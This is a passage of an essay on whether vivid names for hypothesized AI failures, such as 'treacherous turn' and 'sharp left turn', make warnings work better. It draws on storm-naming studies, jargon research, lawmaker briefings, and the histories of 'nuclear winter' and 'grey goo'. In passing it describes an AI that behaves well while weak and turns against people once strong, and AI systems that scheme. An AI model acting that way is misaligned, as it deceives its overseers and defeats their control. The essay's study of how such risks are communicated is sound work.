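Attention alone is a poor measure of how well a name works as a warning. Suppose 20% of recipients notice a plainly worded warning, and 60% of those understand it. Suppose also that 30% notice the warning when it has a vivid name, but only 40% of those understand it. Either way, 12% of recipients both notice and understand the warning. But the vivid name leaves 18% with a mistaken idea of the danger, compared with 8% for the plain wording.

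### Names for storms and heat waves

Meteorologists first named tropical storms because a name is easier to pass on to a ship than a latitude and longitude. The Weather Channel, an American broadcaster, began naming winter storms in 2012. A defender of the practice, quoted in The Daily Beast's *Weather Nerds Go to War*, called a storm's name "something tangible to grab onto" and said it was often among the top hashtags that emergency services used. A popular hashtag helps people find information, but it isn't evidence that they take the storm more seriously.

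Rainear, Lachlan and Lin (2016), in *What's in a #Name?*, tested the effect of storm names on 407 students, who each read one mock tweet from The Weather Channel. Every version included a forecast of up to a foot of snow in parts of New England and a warning to expect travel delays. The storm had no name in one version, was called "Bill" in another, and was called "Zelus" in the third. The students then rated, on seven-point scales, how severe winter storms are, how likely such storms were to affect them, and how much they trusted The Weather Channel.

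| Version of the tweet | Severity | Likelihood of being affected | Trustworthiness of the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| No name | 4.66 | 4.85 | 2.99 |
| "Bill" | 4.73 | 4.94 | 2.83 |
| "Zelus" | 4.70 | 4.77 | 2.93 |

None of the differences was statistically significant. These are preliminary results from a conference, but the article that followed in 2017, also called *What's in a #Name?*, likewise concluded that a name made little difference. The experiment can't rule out a small effect. If the three groups were about equal in size, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in severity between "Bill" and no name is roughly −0.2 to +0.3 points.

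*Don't Sleep On It* (Lin, Rainear and colleagues, 2018) followed this up and suggested a possible "sleeper effect" on perceived severity, one that appears only after a delay. A name might work this way if people remembered it after forgetting the rest of the message. But according to a later summary of the study, people who saw no name rated the storm as most severe.

"Bill" and "Zelus" don't bring snow to mind, so these experiments tested the effect of having a name at all. "Snowtober", a nickname for a storm that hit the American East Coast around Halloween 2011, would have been closer to a vivid name.

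In 2022, Seville's city council and its partners began naming the heat waves they expected to kill the most people. On 24 July they named one "Zoe", two days after it began. About two months later, Metzger, Baharav and colleagues (2024), in *Beliefs and behaviors associated with the first named heat wave in Seville*, surveyed 2,022 adults in southern Spain and Madrid. Almost half knew that a heat wave had been named that summer, but only 6% could recall "Zoe" unprompted. Another 26% said they remembered the name when the survey mentioned it, though some people probably say yes to such questions by mistake.

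Many people noticed the name "Zoe" without learning the category system that gave it meaning. The researchers had planned to compare Seville and Cordoba with areas outside the campaign, but people in those areas recalled the name nearly as often, probably because of news coverage. "Zoe" belonged to the highest of Seville's heat-wave categories, which meant a forecast of at least 30% more deaths than usual. When the survey asked people to pick the right category system from six options, 15% succeeded, slightly fewer than would have by guessing.

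People who recalled "Zoe" unprompted also reported doing slightly more to stay safe. After adjusting for age, gender, income and health, Metzger and colleagues found that these people reported 0.27 more of the five listed ways to avoid the heat and 0.26 more of the three ways to help or warn others. But only 6.1% of those surveyed recalled the name, so even if it caused the whole difference, the gain would be about one extra avoidance measure for every 60 people surveyed (0.27 × 0.061 ≈ 0.016 each).

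There are good reasons to doubt that the name was the cause. People who already worry about heat may follow the news more closely and so remember the name. The survey asked what people did in the last heat wave they remembered, which may not have been Zoe. No other group received the same campaign without a name. Some of the researchers also worked for the centre that supported the project. The researchers acknowledge that they can't establish cause and effect, and call for more evidence before anyone makes policy recommendations.

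### Vivid messages and persuasion

Psychologists have studied vividness for decades by giving some people a vivid message and others a dull one with the same purpose. The vivid version might add a photograph, tell one patient's story instead of giving statistics, or use concrete words. *Revealing the elusive effects of vividness* (Blondé and Girandola, 2016) combined 43 such experiments, with 7,575 participants in all.

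The researchers measured each effect as d, the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. Vivid messages had an average effect of 0.31 on attitudes and 0.39 on what people said they intended to do. After they removed the most extreme results, the averages fell to 0.17 and 0.22.

These are small effects. If opinions follow a normal distribution and vary equally in both groups, a d of 0.17 means that a randomly chosen reader of the vivid message would have the more favourable attitude about 55% of the time when paired with a randomly chosen reader of the dull one. With no effect, it would be 50%. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect this small, an experiment needs about

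n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.17² ≈ 543

people in each group. The storm experiment had about 136, so it would probably have missed an effect of this size.

The effect also varied widely between experiments. In some, vivid messages persuaded people less, perhaps because the vivid material distracted them from the argument. Warnings about AI may benefit less than advertisements do, because they concern a negative topic. Vividness had a larger effect on attitudes for positive topics, such as a product for sale, than for negative ones, such as HIV testing. The estimated gap was 0.41, larger than the average effect, although the researchers found no reliable gap for intentions.

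Blondé and Girandola also describe two earlier experiments in which vivid wording led people to rate a message as more persuasive without changing their attitudes. This is a reason not to judge a name by how striking it sounds. A researcher and their colleagues may all find "treacherous turn" a powerful phrase, but it could still fail to change anyone's mind.

Smith and Shaffer argue in *Vividness Can Undermine or Enhance Message Processing* that vivid elements can help or hinder persuasion depending on how well they match the message's theme, which could explain the mixed results. By this standard, "treacherous turn" is a better name for Bostrom's AI that hides its plans than for his AI that begins with no plan. However, Blondé and Girandola found no reliable difference between experiments whose vivid material matched the argument and those whose material did not.

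None of this research tests the effect of a two- or three-word name on its own. A photograph or a patient's story gives people much more to imagine than "sharp left turn" does, so the effect of a vivid name could well be smaller. The meta-analysis also covers only attitudes and intentions, and people often don't do what they intend.

### Unfamiliar words and false familiarity

A name can save busy people time only if they understand it. In *Jargon as a barrier to effective science communication* (2019), Bullock, Colón Amill and colleagues gave 650 American adults short paragraphs about self-driving cars, surgical robots and the 3D printing of living tissue. One version of each paragraph contained ten technical terms, and the other replaced them with simpler words. Half the participants could also see a term's definition by moving the mouse over it.

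People rated the technical versions 4.57 out of 7 for ease of reading, compared with 5.27 for the simpler ones. Defining the terms made no detectable difference. Ohio State News' *The use of jargon kills people's interest in science, politics* quotes Hillary Shulman, one of the researchers, as saying that too many people think defining their terms is enough. She considers jargon appropriate for scientific audiences.

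The experiment did not test the advice to give a name and its description together, although the result seems to contradict it. Readers had to move the mouse to see a definition, and some may not have bothered. They would not need to do this if the writer put the definition in the sentence itself. The text also had ten technical terms in three sentences, far more than one name. The researchers measured how easy the text felt, partly by asking whether the terms seemed familiar, but did not test what people had understood.

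The effect on perceived risk is more surprising. The researchers estimated it by multiplying three links in a chain. Readers of the simpler text rated it 0.73 points easier to read. Each extra point of ease went with 0.30 points less resistance to the text, such as finding it pushy or not credible. Each extra point of resistance went with 0.51 points more perceived risk from the technology. The product is

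0.73 × (−0.30) × 0.51 ≈ −0.11.

The jargon therefore made the technologies seem slightly more dangerous by this route than the simpler wording did. Its readers seemed more worried because they distrusted a text that mostly explained how useful technologies work. If the text were itself a warning, the same distrust could lead them to dismiss the danger, so the result is weak support for using jargon to warn people about AI. The researchers also measured ease, resistance and risk in a single session, so they could not be sure that each one caused the next.

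*The Effects of Jargon on Processing Fluency, Self-Perceptions, and Scientific Engagement*, by the same team, reports that jargon also reduced people's interest in science and their sense of understanding it. Its experiment also had 650 participants, so the two papers may describe the same people and should not count as independent confirmations.

"Foom" is obvious jargon. "Sharp left turn" is closer to what WAMC's *The Dangers of Hidden Jargon in Communicating Science* (2017) calls "hidden jargon", familiar words with a special meaning. The most deceptive examples are terms that even experts no longer recognize as jargon. The neutral description of the same idea, "capabilities generalize further than alignment", has this problem too. A specialist may think it is ordinary English, but a minister could take "alignment" to mean agreement between countries and "generalize" to mean speaking in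 broad terms.

Simpler words still leave some risk of false understanding. *Jargon avoidance in the public communication of science* describes an "easiness effect", in which people overestimate how well they understand a subject because the text was easy to read. A legislator who reads that an AI might "stop cooperating once it is strong" may feel well informed without having learned why anyone expects this, but at least has a roughly correct idea of what the warning is about.

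### Which words worked on lawmakers

Leticia García Martínez is a policy adviser at ControlAI, which campaigns against the development of superintelligent AI. Her *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2025) describes meetings with members of the UK Parliament and of the legislatures in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. About 80% to 85% of these lawmakers were only somewhat familiar with AI, and few of their staff had time to research it.

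She advises against terms such as "AGI" (artificial general intelligence), "frontier systems" and "jailbreaking", which are likely to confuse people, and prefers to explain the underlying idea. She also warns against raising complex ideas, such as AI systems that scheme, before explaining how AI works. Some people she met assumed that only a conscious or evil system could scheme. They would probably make the same mistake about a "treacherous turn".

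But she does want politicians to remember what she tells them. A lawmaker who supports a campaign has to explain the decision to voters and colleagues, and one who can't repeat the argument will be reluctant to speak about it. She recommends lines such as "AI is grown, not built" to introduce the point that developers train AI systems without programming each ability and do not fully understand the result.

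This line is short and vivid, but it is a sentence, not a name. A listener can disagree with it or repeat it as a reason. A lawmaker who repeats "sharp left turn" passes on only a label, and the next listener will ask for an explanation. The line also describes how companies make AI now, so an expert can check it without waiting for a disaster. Her experience therefore gives some support to vivid language in warnings, but very little to vivid names for hypothesized failures.

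Vivid comparisons also had a drawback in these meetings. García Martínez sometimes compares AI with bridges, medicines or aircraft, which must meet safety standards before the public can use them. The comparison can help, but the conversation may then turn to bridges and use up the time available for AI.

A name also saves little time in a meeting. Her briefings lasted about 45 minutes, and a 35-word description takes about fifteen seconds to say aloud. A short name would be more useful afterwards, when the lawmaker has thirty seconds with a colleague, but only if the colleague already knows it.

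García Martínez had given 140 introductory briefings, 126 to politicians and the rest to staff, when she wrote *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2026). ControlAI asks lawmakers to sign a statement whose first sentence refers to "the risk of extinction from AI". Early on, the campaign showed it to several staffers and members of Parliament, who all predicted that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". By February 2026, more than 100 lawmakers had signed.

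The prediction was wrong, so a blunt, plain word did not stop politicians from taking a public position. We can't tell whether it helped, because ControlAI did not ask a comparison group of lawmakers to sign a milder version. The source of the claim may have mattered more than its wording. García Martínez found that saying "AI poses an extinction risk" invited the question of how she knew, but the claim carried more weight when she showed lawmakers a list of Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads who had endorsed it.

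Changes in the success rate also suggest that other things mattered. In May 2025, about one in three of the lawmakers García Martínez had met supported the campaign. A year later the rate was about 48.5%, according to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* (lgonza, 2026). The later figure excludes politicians who supported the campaign before a meeting, so the two may not be fully comparable. If the rate did rise, the word "extinction" can't explain it, because the statement contained that word throughout. García Martínez gives more likely reasons. The first supporters were hard to find, but after 40 or 50 had signed, they began to introduce her to colleagues, and others found it easier to join people they trusted.

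lgonza and a co-author compare the campaign with eight others and conclude that it was among the fastest, with 125 signatures in about sixteen months. They belong to a group that works with ControlAI and say so. Their comparison covers staff, methods and the novelty of the issue, but not wording, so it can't show which words worked.

Signing is also only the first step in acting on a warning. One lawmaker interrupted García Martínez to ask what they could do about the problem, since they could go home "very aware" and still not know. After that, she began to mention practical next steps earlier in her briefings. A memorable name for a failure doesn't include those steps. A legislator who remembers "treacherous turn" might know to distrust an AI's good behaviour but still not know what to vote for.

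### The words in recent public warnings

Prominent warnings to the public tend to describe an outcome without naming a mechanism. The table gives five examples. The 2023 statement is the one García Martínez shows to lawmakers. Peter Kyle was the UK's technology secretary when he gave his speech at the Munich Security Conference.

| Warning | Words for the danger | Kind of wording |
|---|---|---|
| Statement by AI scientists and company heads, 2023 | "the risk of extinction from AI" | Neutral description |
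| Kyle's speech, 2025 | Losing oversight and control of advanced AI, particularly AGI | Neutral description with an established short name |
| Yudkowsky and Soares's book, 2025 | *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (title) | A plain sentence |
| ControlAI's UK statement, from 2024 | Extinction, and "superintelligent AI systems" that would compromise security | Neutral description with an established short name |
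| Proposed amendment to a UK cyber security bill, 2026 | "AI security or operational emergency" | Plain short name with a legal definition |

The book's title is the most telling example, because one of its authors coined "sharp left turn". The title, written for a general audience, uses six ordinary words to state a condition and its result, and a reader can reject that claim without learning any vocabulary. Its bluntness, rather than any image, makes it memorable. However, a title is only a small part of a book, and "Sharp Left Turn" would have been a confusing title for many reasons besides its vividness.

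These warnings do use the short names "superintelligence" and "AGI", but both are older terms for a kind of AI rather than for a way it might fail. A politician can use "superintelligence" after a one-sentence explanation, and García Martínez reports that members of both houses of Parliament have done so in debates.

A warning that describes only an outcome, such as "extinction," makes clear how bad the result would be but not how it would come about. A lawmaker can therefore sign a statement about extinction without knowing any threat model. This makes it easier for people with different theories to sign, but it gives critics little to examine.

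The amendment would allow a minister to order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an "AI security or operational emergency". It defines this as a situation with a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to critical infrastructure, serious harm to national security or severe harm to human life. The short name saves words in the rest of the text, but officials would have to apply the definition. Legislators could not use "sharp left turn" in this way without first choosing one of its meanings. A group of MPs proposed the amendment in March 2026, and the House of Commons had not considered it when lgonza's post appeared that May.

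### Whether a name makes a failure seem likelier

Critics of vivid warnings can point to the conjunction fallacy, the error of judging two things together to be more probable than one of them alone. In 1983 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman told 142 students about a woman called Linda, who was outspoken and had cared about social justice as a student. They asked which was more probable, that Linda was a bank teller or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. About 85% chose the second answer, which can't be more probable because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman found the same error in predictions. They asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in the following year. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet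 Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would then suspend relations. The second group gave higher estimates, although its scenario required an extra event. The invasion supplied a reason for the break and made the story easier to believe.

People can make the same error with threat models. Bostrom's story of driverless trucks and excited researchers includes many events that a treacherous turn does not require, and these details can make the story both more convincing and less probable.

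A defender of vivid names can reply that a name alone gives readers no extra event to misjudge. "Treacherous turn", for example, adds no truck or laboratory to the scenario. This is logically correct, and the storm experiment gives it some support. When tweets about winter storms added only a name, "Bill" or "Zelus", students did not rate the storms as significantly more severe or more likely to affect them.

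The reply is weaker for names that contain an image, because readers may supply the missing details. Someone who hears "sharp left turn" may imagine a sudden change, as the reader who argued with Byrnes did. They are then judging a narrower scenario than the one Soares described, and may find it more convincing because it is easy to picture or less convincing because it sounds like science fiction. "Bill" suggests nothing about a storm's speed, so the storm experiment can't show which reaction is more common.

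People also tend to judge events as more likely when examples come to mind easily, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. If a vivid name is easier to remember than a dull one, it could raise people's estimates weeks later without adding any detail. Blondé and Girandola found that vivid messages had larger effects in experiments whose participants remembered more, but only eight experiments on attitudes and four on intentions reported how much participants remembered. They also describe a study in which photographs made arguments easier to remember and changed people's judgements, but better memory did not seem to cause the change.

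A direct test would be fairly cheap. Researchers could describe an unfamiliar AI failure to three groups, using a vivid name for one, a plain name for another and no name for the third. A month later, they could ask everyone how likely the failure is, how quickly it would happen and what would cause it. If the vivid name raised the likelihood estimates, the answers about speed and cause would help show whether people had added details of their own. With 543 people in each group, the study would need about 1,630 participants who completed both sessions, fewer than answered the survey in Spain.

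Even if the survey clearly showed that a vivid name doubled people's estimates, it would not show whether the name had corrected complacency or created a false alarm. Weather forecasters can compare their warnings with the storms that arrive and learn whether the public is too worried or not worried enough, but there is no such record for a failure that nobody has observed.

A name may also make people assume that someone has already checked the danger. In Spain, 52% of those who recognized "Zoe" when prompted agreed that named weather events are more dangerous than unnamed ones, compared with 40% of those who did not remember it. That belief is reasonable for heat waves in Seville, because the city and its partners name only the events in their highest category. But anyone can name an AI failure without meeting any threshold, so a busy reader can't judge from the existence of a name how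 likely or serious the failure is.

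## Two earlier names for unseen catastrophes: nuclear winter and grey goo

Most names for AI failures are too new for anyone to know how they will fare over decades, but "nuclear winter" and "grey goo" date from the 1980s. Both are short, vivid names for catastrophes that nobody has seen. Scientists have spent decades calculating whether a nuclear winter could happen, while the engineer who introduced the term "grey goo" later complained about the discussion it started.

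### The calculation behind "nuclear winter"

A nuclear winter is a long period of cold and darkness after a nuclear war. Bombs set cities on fire, and some of the sooty smoke rises into the stratosphere, above the rain that would otherwise wash it out. The soot absorbs sunlight there, and the ground below cools.

In 1982, Paul Crutzen and John Birks estimated how far smoke from forests burning after a nuclear war would dim the sun, but they did not calculate temperatures. They subtitled their paper "Twilight at Noon", a vivid phrase that never became the usual name for nuclear winter.

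Turco, Toon and colleagues (1983), in *Nuclear winter*, added smoke from burning cities and calculated the cooling with models they had developed for volcanic eruptions. One of them, the astronomer Carl Sagan (1983), wrote in the magazine *Parade* that the volcanic calculations had agreed well with measured temperatures. He added that those eruptions had usually cooled the Earth by only a fraction of a degree, so a nuclear war lay far outside the range in which the team had checked its method.

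The team's main scenario was a war with a total yield of 5,000 megatons. According to the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), the team calculated that this would produce about 225 million tonnes of smoke and cool the northern continents to about −23 °C, up to 35 °C colder than before. The team expected the oceans to reduce the cooling by about 30%, which would leave a drop of roughly 25 °C.

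The calculation existed before the name appeared in the paper's title. Sagan's *Parade* article calls the paper "Global Atmospheric Consequences of Nuclear War", but when *Science* published it on 23 December 1983, the title began with "Nuclear Winter". Reason's critical magazine article *Nuclear Winter* (1985) credits Richard Turco with the name, while Browne's *Nuclear winter theorists pull back* (1990) credits all five of the paper's authors.

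Sagan presented the results in Washington on Halloween 1983, almost two months before the paper came out. Fellman, in *'Nuclear Winter' Comes In From The Cold*, recalls front-page headlines. Timing may have helped as much as the name. Reason quotes a person involved in the publicity who thought reporters back from the American invasion of Grenada needed another story.

Sagan's article for the general public in *Parade* was titled "Nuclear Winter". Sagan (1983) argued for cutting arsenals to a small percentage of their size in an article for the policy readers of *Foreign Affairs*, which had the plainer title "Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe". Editors may have chosen the titles, but the argument reached both audiences.

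### What political leaders did with the warning

In *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?*, Scouras, Ice and Proper (2024) reviewed the scientific and policy literature and found plenty of evidence that the warning reached the American government. Scientists testified to Congress several times in 1984 and 1985. Congress ordered the Department of Defense to review the research, then asked it to redo the report the following year. Congress also required the United States to discuss joint studies with the Soviet Union.

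But the interest began before the name, though the name may have increased it. Congress had held hearings in September 1982 in response to Crutzen and Birks, and the government was already paying for research on how nuclear war would affect the atmosphere.

The evidence that the warning changed policy is much weaker, and each side used it to support what it already wanted. The Department of Defense concluded that the research only strengthened the existing policy of preventing nuclear war, and warned against relaxing deterrence in the hope that the climate would deter the Soviet Union. Sagan wanted the world to keep fewer warheads than would cause a nuclear winter, a threshold he put at between 500 and 2,000. President Reagan used the danger of nuclear winter to justify his missile defence programme, and the Soviet government used it to argue that even a limited nuclear war would be devastating.

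Some people have since claimed that nuclear winter persuaded both governments to cut their arsenals in the late 1980s. Scouras and colleagues found no definitive evidence for this, and they consider it particularly speculative to call the idea a major factor in ending the Cold War.

### A milder forecast and a rival name

The 1983 model was one-dimensional, meaning it calculated how conditions change with height but not from place to place. It also treated the whole planet as land, but oceans cool slowly, and winds carry some of their heat over the continents.

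Thompson and Schneider's *Nuclear winter reappraised* (1986) presented results from a three-dimensional model that included the oceans. According to Ossoff (2016), the modeled temperature changes amounted to a "nuclear fall", or "nuclear autumn", and would be apocalyptic only in the worst case.

"Nuclear autumn" shows one way a vivid name can help critics. Seasons form a rough temperature scale, so Thompson and Schneider could change one word to show that they accepted the mechanism but disputed the size of its effect. Nobody can do the same with "sharp left turn". However, autumn is also a pleasant season, so the label might suggest that the consequences would be harmless, even though most of the studies that found less drastic effects than the 1983 paper still found significant ones worldwide.

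Estimates of the cooling changed less than the shift from "nuclear winter" to "nuclear autumn" suggests. In 1985, the National Research Council, an American scientific advisory body, estimated a cooling of 10 to 20 °C. *Climate and Smoke*, by Turco, Toon and colleagues, gave a similar range in 1990 for average midsummer cooling over land. They had projected an average of 10 to 25 °C in 1983, but for annual average sunlight, so the figures are not fully comparable.

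In *The Melting of 'Nuclear Winter'*, published in the *Wall Street Journal* in November 1986, Seitz (1986) wrote that the theory had "been laid to rest" beside the "Energy Crisis" and the "Population Bomb". He was attacking an extreme part of the theory, the claim that a war of only 100 megatons could bring on a nuclear winter. But because he listed nuclear winter with other slogans, a reader could easily conclude that scientists had abandoned the whole idea.

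Martin (1988) argued in *Nuclear winter* that political interests seemed to have influenced how much attention scientists gave the subject, some of the assumptions in their models, and the criticisms of their work. Edward Teller, a physicist at the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, called Sagan a "propagandizer". According to *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025), Teller did not directly deny that the planet might cool, but argued that too much was uncertain.

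### Where the modelling stands now

Research on nuclear winter almost stopped after the Cold War and resumed in 2007, when a group including Toon and Alan Robock studied a hypothetical war between India and Pakistan. They assumed each country would explode 50 bombs of 15 kilotons on crowded cities, putting about 5 million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere. Their model gave an average global cooling of 1.25 °C and about 10% less rain and snow.

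In 2018, Jon Reisner and colleagues at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory modelled the fires in more detail. Only 0.20 to 0.24 million tonnes of soot rose above 12 kilometres, and they found no nuclear winter. But when they put the full 5 million tonnes into their climate model, temperatures fell by up to 2 °C. The two groups therefore broadly agree about how that much soot would affect the climate, but their estimates of how much would rise that high differ by a factor of more than 20.

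Robock, Toon and a colleague objected that the fire Los Alamos simulated was not typical of a nuclear attack on a dense city. In 2020, researchers at Lawrence Livermore found a larger effect than Los Alamos had found, but it did not last as long as Robock's group expected.

| When | War modelled | Estimated cooling |
|---|---|---|
| 1983 | United States and Soviet Union | 10 to 25 °C on average over land |
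| 1985 | United States and Soviet Union | 10 to 20 °C |
| 2007 | Large war between the United States and Russia | 7 to 8 °C on average worldwide, for years |
| 2007 | India and Pakistan | 1.25 °C on average worldwide |
| 2018 | India and Pakistan | Little effect |

The rows use different measures, so the table does not show a steady decline. A worldwide average includes the oceans, which cool less than land.

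In June 2025, the National Academies published a review that Congress had requested. The committee found that too little modelling had been done, and that it had not been organized or tested enough. It recommended that several groups run their models on the same inputs and compare the results. The committee did no modelling of its own and did not take a side. Ross expects a United Nations panel to publish its own study in 2027.

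The name has become less useful as the research has become more detailed. Ross writes that since 2007 researchers have focused less on whether a war meets the "amorphous threshold" of a nuclear winter and more on how different amounts of cooling would affect food supplies and ecosystems. Scouras and colleagues think the term should describe only a significant fall in temperature, but they also use it for modest ones to save words. The committee chose a neutral title that covers both slight and severe cooling.

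### Grey goo

The engineer K. Eric Drexler introduced grey goo in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. He was writing about nanotechnology, by which he meant building things molecule by molecule. In the scenario, as summarized by University of Toronto Magazine, tiny self-copying machines called replicators run on sunlight, drift on the wind and feed on naturally occurring chemicals. They consume every living thing on Earth and leave a grey goo behind.

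The danger comes from repeated doubling. Suppose, for illustration, that every replicator makes one copy of itself each 15 minutes and never runs out of energy or material. One replicator would double 40 times in ten hours, which gives

2⁴⁰ ≈ 1.1 trillion replicators.

The arithmetic is correct, but it can't show whether anyone could build such a machine, how fast it would copy itself outdoors, or what would stop it. Yudkowsky's equation for foom has the same gap, because it gives the shape of the growth but not its rate.

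The idea spread mainly through popular writing. World Wide Words' *Grey goo* describes a warning by Bill Joy of Sun Microsystems that such machines might escape control and turn the planet into a useless mass. Michael Crichton used the idea in his 2002 novel *Prey*, in which swarms of tiny flying robots evolve and infect people. These robots differ from Drexler's, but many readers probably learned of the danger from the novel.

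In June 2004, Drexler and Chris Phoenix published a paper called "Safe exponential manufacturing". Drexler (2004) discussed it in the *Times Higher Education* article *You have been 'grey gooed'*, where he said that molecular-scale manufacturing is simpler and more efficient with machines that do not copy themselves. A machine inside a desktop factory can get its materials and instructions from outside, while a self-copying machine, or replicator, on the loose would have to find its own materials and carry its own instructions. Manufacturers would therefore have little reason to build such a replicator.

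According to the press release reprinted in Nanobot's *Gray Goo Who?* (2004), runaway replicators are still theoretically possible. Phoenix said that they could result only from deliberate and difficult engineering, not from an accident. He worried more that people would use molecular factories to make huge numbers of non-replicating weapons.

Drexler later wrote that the talk of grey goo that followed his warning had spurred fears that hampered rational public debate, and had diverted attention from serious issues such as strategic competition. Rincon (2004), in *Nanotech guru turns back on 'goo'*, reported for the BBC that Drexler had underestimated the impact his warning would have. Drexler did not separate the name from the scenario, so we can't tell whether a duller name would have prevented these problems.

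The distraction was not complete, either. The campaign group ETC Group's *Nanotech News in Living Colour* (May/June 2004) reported that people in Europe and North America were openly discussing the health and environmental risks of existing nanoscale materials, in sharp contrast to a year earlier. But the group thought governments were at least a decade late. Talk of grey goo may have contributed to that delay or helped to end it.

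The name also helped to spread the correction. The paper's title does not mention goo, but the press release used the phrase "Nanotechnology Pioneer Slays Grey Goo Myths", and the BBC put "goo" in its headline. The correction still spread slowly. Nanowerk's *Nanotechnology guru turns back on goo* (2008) repeated the BBC report as if it were new, more than three years after the BBC published it.

### The two names compared

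| | Nuclear winter | Grey goo |
|---|---|---|
| Did the idea draw scrutiny? | Yes. More than 25 researchers produced eleven comprehensive studies in the eight years after 1983. | Yes, but much of the attention was popular, and Drexler helped write the main correction 18 years later. |
| Did scrutiny change the claim? | Yes. Estimates for a large war became milder, and the amount of soot is still in dispute. | Yes. An accident that nanotechnology might cause became a machine that nobody needs to build. |
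| Did the audience hear of the change? | Partly. Newspapers reported it, and one exaggerated it. | Partly. The BBC and others reported it. |

The last row is the least certain because press coverage does not show what readers believed afterwards. Scouras and colleagues deliberately left the public's response to nuclear winter for others to study.

Both names are two words long and vivid, so neither length nor vividness is likely to explain why nuclear winter drew so much more technical work. A better explanation is that its authors published a calculation that others could check piece by piece. The amount of soot in the stratosphere is roughly

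fuel burned × soot per tonne of fuel × share of the soot that rises high enough.

A critic can dispute any of these terms without rejecting the others. If each of the three could be half or twice its best estimate, the result could be anywhere from an eighth to eight times the best estimate, so researchers had good reason to measure them. Science Musings (1986) describes one attempt to do so, in which American agencies set fire to 600 acres of forest near Los Angeles and flew aircraft through the smoke. Researchers could not run a similar test for grey goo, because they had no replicators whose doubling time they could measure.

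Soares gave reasons to expect a "sharp left turn" but no quantity to measure, so the term is closer to grey goo in this respect. "Hot mess" is closer to nuclear winter, because researchers can calculate how consistent a model's errors are.

The two cases differed in more than the calculation. Thousands of nuclear weapons already existed, the two superpowers were hostile, and government agencies paid for much of the research on nuclear winter. Sagan was famous and the paper appeared in a leading journal, whereas Drexler's book was for general readers and described machines that nobody could build. Two cases are too few to tell how much each difference mattered.

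Both names are also famous, so they don't represent vivid names in general. "Twilight at Noon" described a similar danger a year before the term "nuclear winter" appeared, and few people remember it. Neither catastrophe has happened, so the two histories can show how people revised a warning but not whether they were right to worry.

Ozone loss from a nuclear war would make a closer comparison with nuclear winter. Scientists modelled it before 1983 and drew policy recommendations from it, but it had only a plain name. Historians could compare the hearings, funding and press coverage that each danger received. Both dangers involve the same weapons and a similar period, although a difference in attention might still reflect how severe people thought each danger was.

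## The alternative: long neutral descriptions

A researcher can warn people about an AI failure without naming it. Instead of writing "treacherous turn", they can say each time that an AI might cooperate while it is weak and act against people once it is strong. Newcomers can follow that sentence without looking anything up, and critics can dispute one part of it and accept the rest. Researchers can also revise a description as they learn more, which is harder to do with a name. Scientists who expected milder cooling after a nuclear war had to make their case while people were already calling it "nuclear winter".

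### What a new term costs

The philosopher Amanda Askell makes one of the fullest cases against new terms in *Against jargon* (2017). She agrees with George Orwell that writers should prefer everyday English to jargon, but she doesn't oppose all new terms, since people couldn't keep calling gold "that sparkly yellow stuff". By "jargon" she means a new term whose benefits don't justify its drawbacks in a particular context. "Equitable relief" may be useful between lawyers but jargon in a politician's speech to voters. By the same reasoning, "sharp left turn" could be useful on the Alignment Forum but jargon in a briefing for ministers.

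Askell lists six costs:

1. **Barrier to entry.** Newcomers have to learn the term before they can take part.
2. **Alienation.** Outsiders may feel excluded, or just find the term weird.
3. **Harder discussion between groups.** People with separate vocabularies struggle to talk to each other and may wrongly doubt each other's competence.
4. **False precision.** People assume that a concept with a name is precise and that everyone understands it in the same way, so they talk past each other.
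5. **Undue ownership.** Whoever coins a term gains a kind of patent on an idea that others already had.
6. **Undue credibility.** A name suggests that an idea is important enough to need one.

To explain undue ownership, Askell invents the word "glopping" for debating an issue while one participant is emotional or defensive. "Avoid glopping" sounds like new advice but is old, and people who give that advice may feel obliged to mention glopping. Similarly, anyone who wonders whether an AI's good behaviour will last may feel obliged to cite Bostrom, although that worry easily occurs to people who have not read his book.

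False precision and undue credibility are probably the most serious drawbacks of coining a term for a hypothesized failure, because nobody can correct either impression by examining a case. Askell also points out that people have selfish reasons to coin terms. A new term is satisfying to invent, marks its users as insiders and can hide how vague an idea is.

She suggests five questions to ask before introducing a term. The table applies them to "sharp left turn".

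| Askell's question | Answer for "sharp left turn" |
|---|---|
| Is the concept useful enough, and hard enough to convey briefly, to need a term? | Probably, although one sentence can convey the outline. |
| Are people likely to build on it? | Yes. Krakovna's team and several critics did. |
| Did the author define it precisely in plain English and admit any imprecision? | Partly. Soares summarized it and distinguished it from self-improvement, but "really well" and "really far" set no threshold. |
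| Is the term as close as possible to a common description? | No. It mentions neither abilities nor alignment. |
| Could it cause problems with a wider audience? | Yes. It sounds like ordinary English, so readers may not realize that it has a special meaning. |

Askell would give up some brevity to satisfy the fourth question, and prefers "emotionally charged debating" to "glopping". But her replacement is still a short, plain name, so her essay is a better argument for plain names than for long descriptions.

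She says people who want to use an existing term should also ask whether everyone in the audience knows it, whether the concept is precise enough to prevent misunderstanding, and whether a more accessible description would do.

### Suggestive names

A different objection is that a name can mislead the researchers who use it. Alex Turner (TurnTrout) argues this in *Dreams of AI alignment* (2024), drawing on Drew McDermott's *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976).

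McDermott complained that researchers gave parts of their programs names such as "UNDERSTAND" and "GOAL". Ordinary programmers benefit from naming a routine after its purpose, because they already know how to do the task. But researchers who call the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND" have assumed what they set out to show, and may fool themselves and others. McDermott proposed calling the loop "G0034" and then trying to convince someone that G0034 understood anything. A researcher whose theory was that understanding consists of finding intersections in networks could instead call it "NODE-NET-INTERSECTION-FINDER". According to Jocelyn Ireson-Paine's summary, *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, McDermott admitted to making the mistakes he ridiculed.

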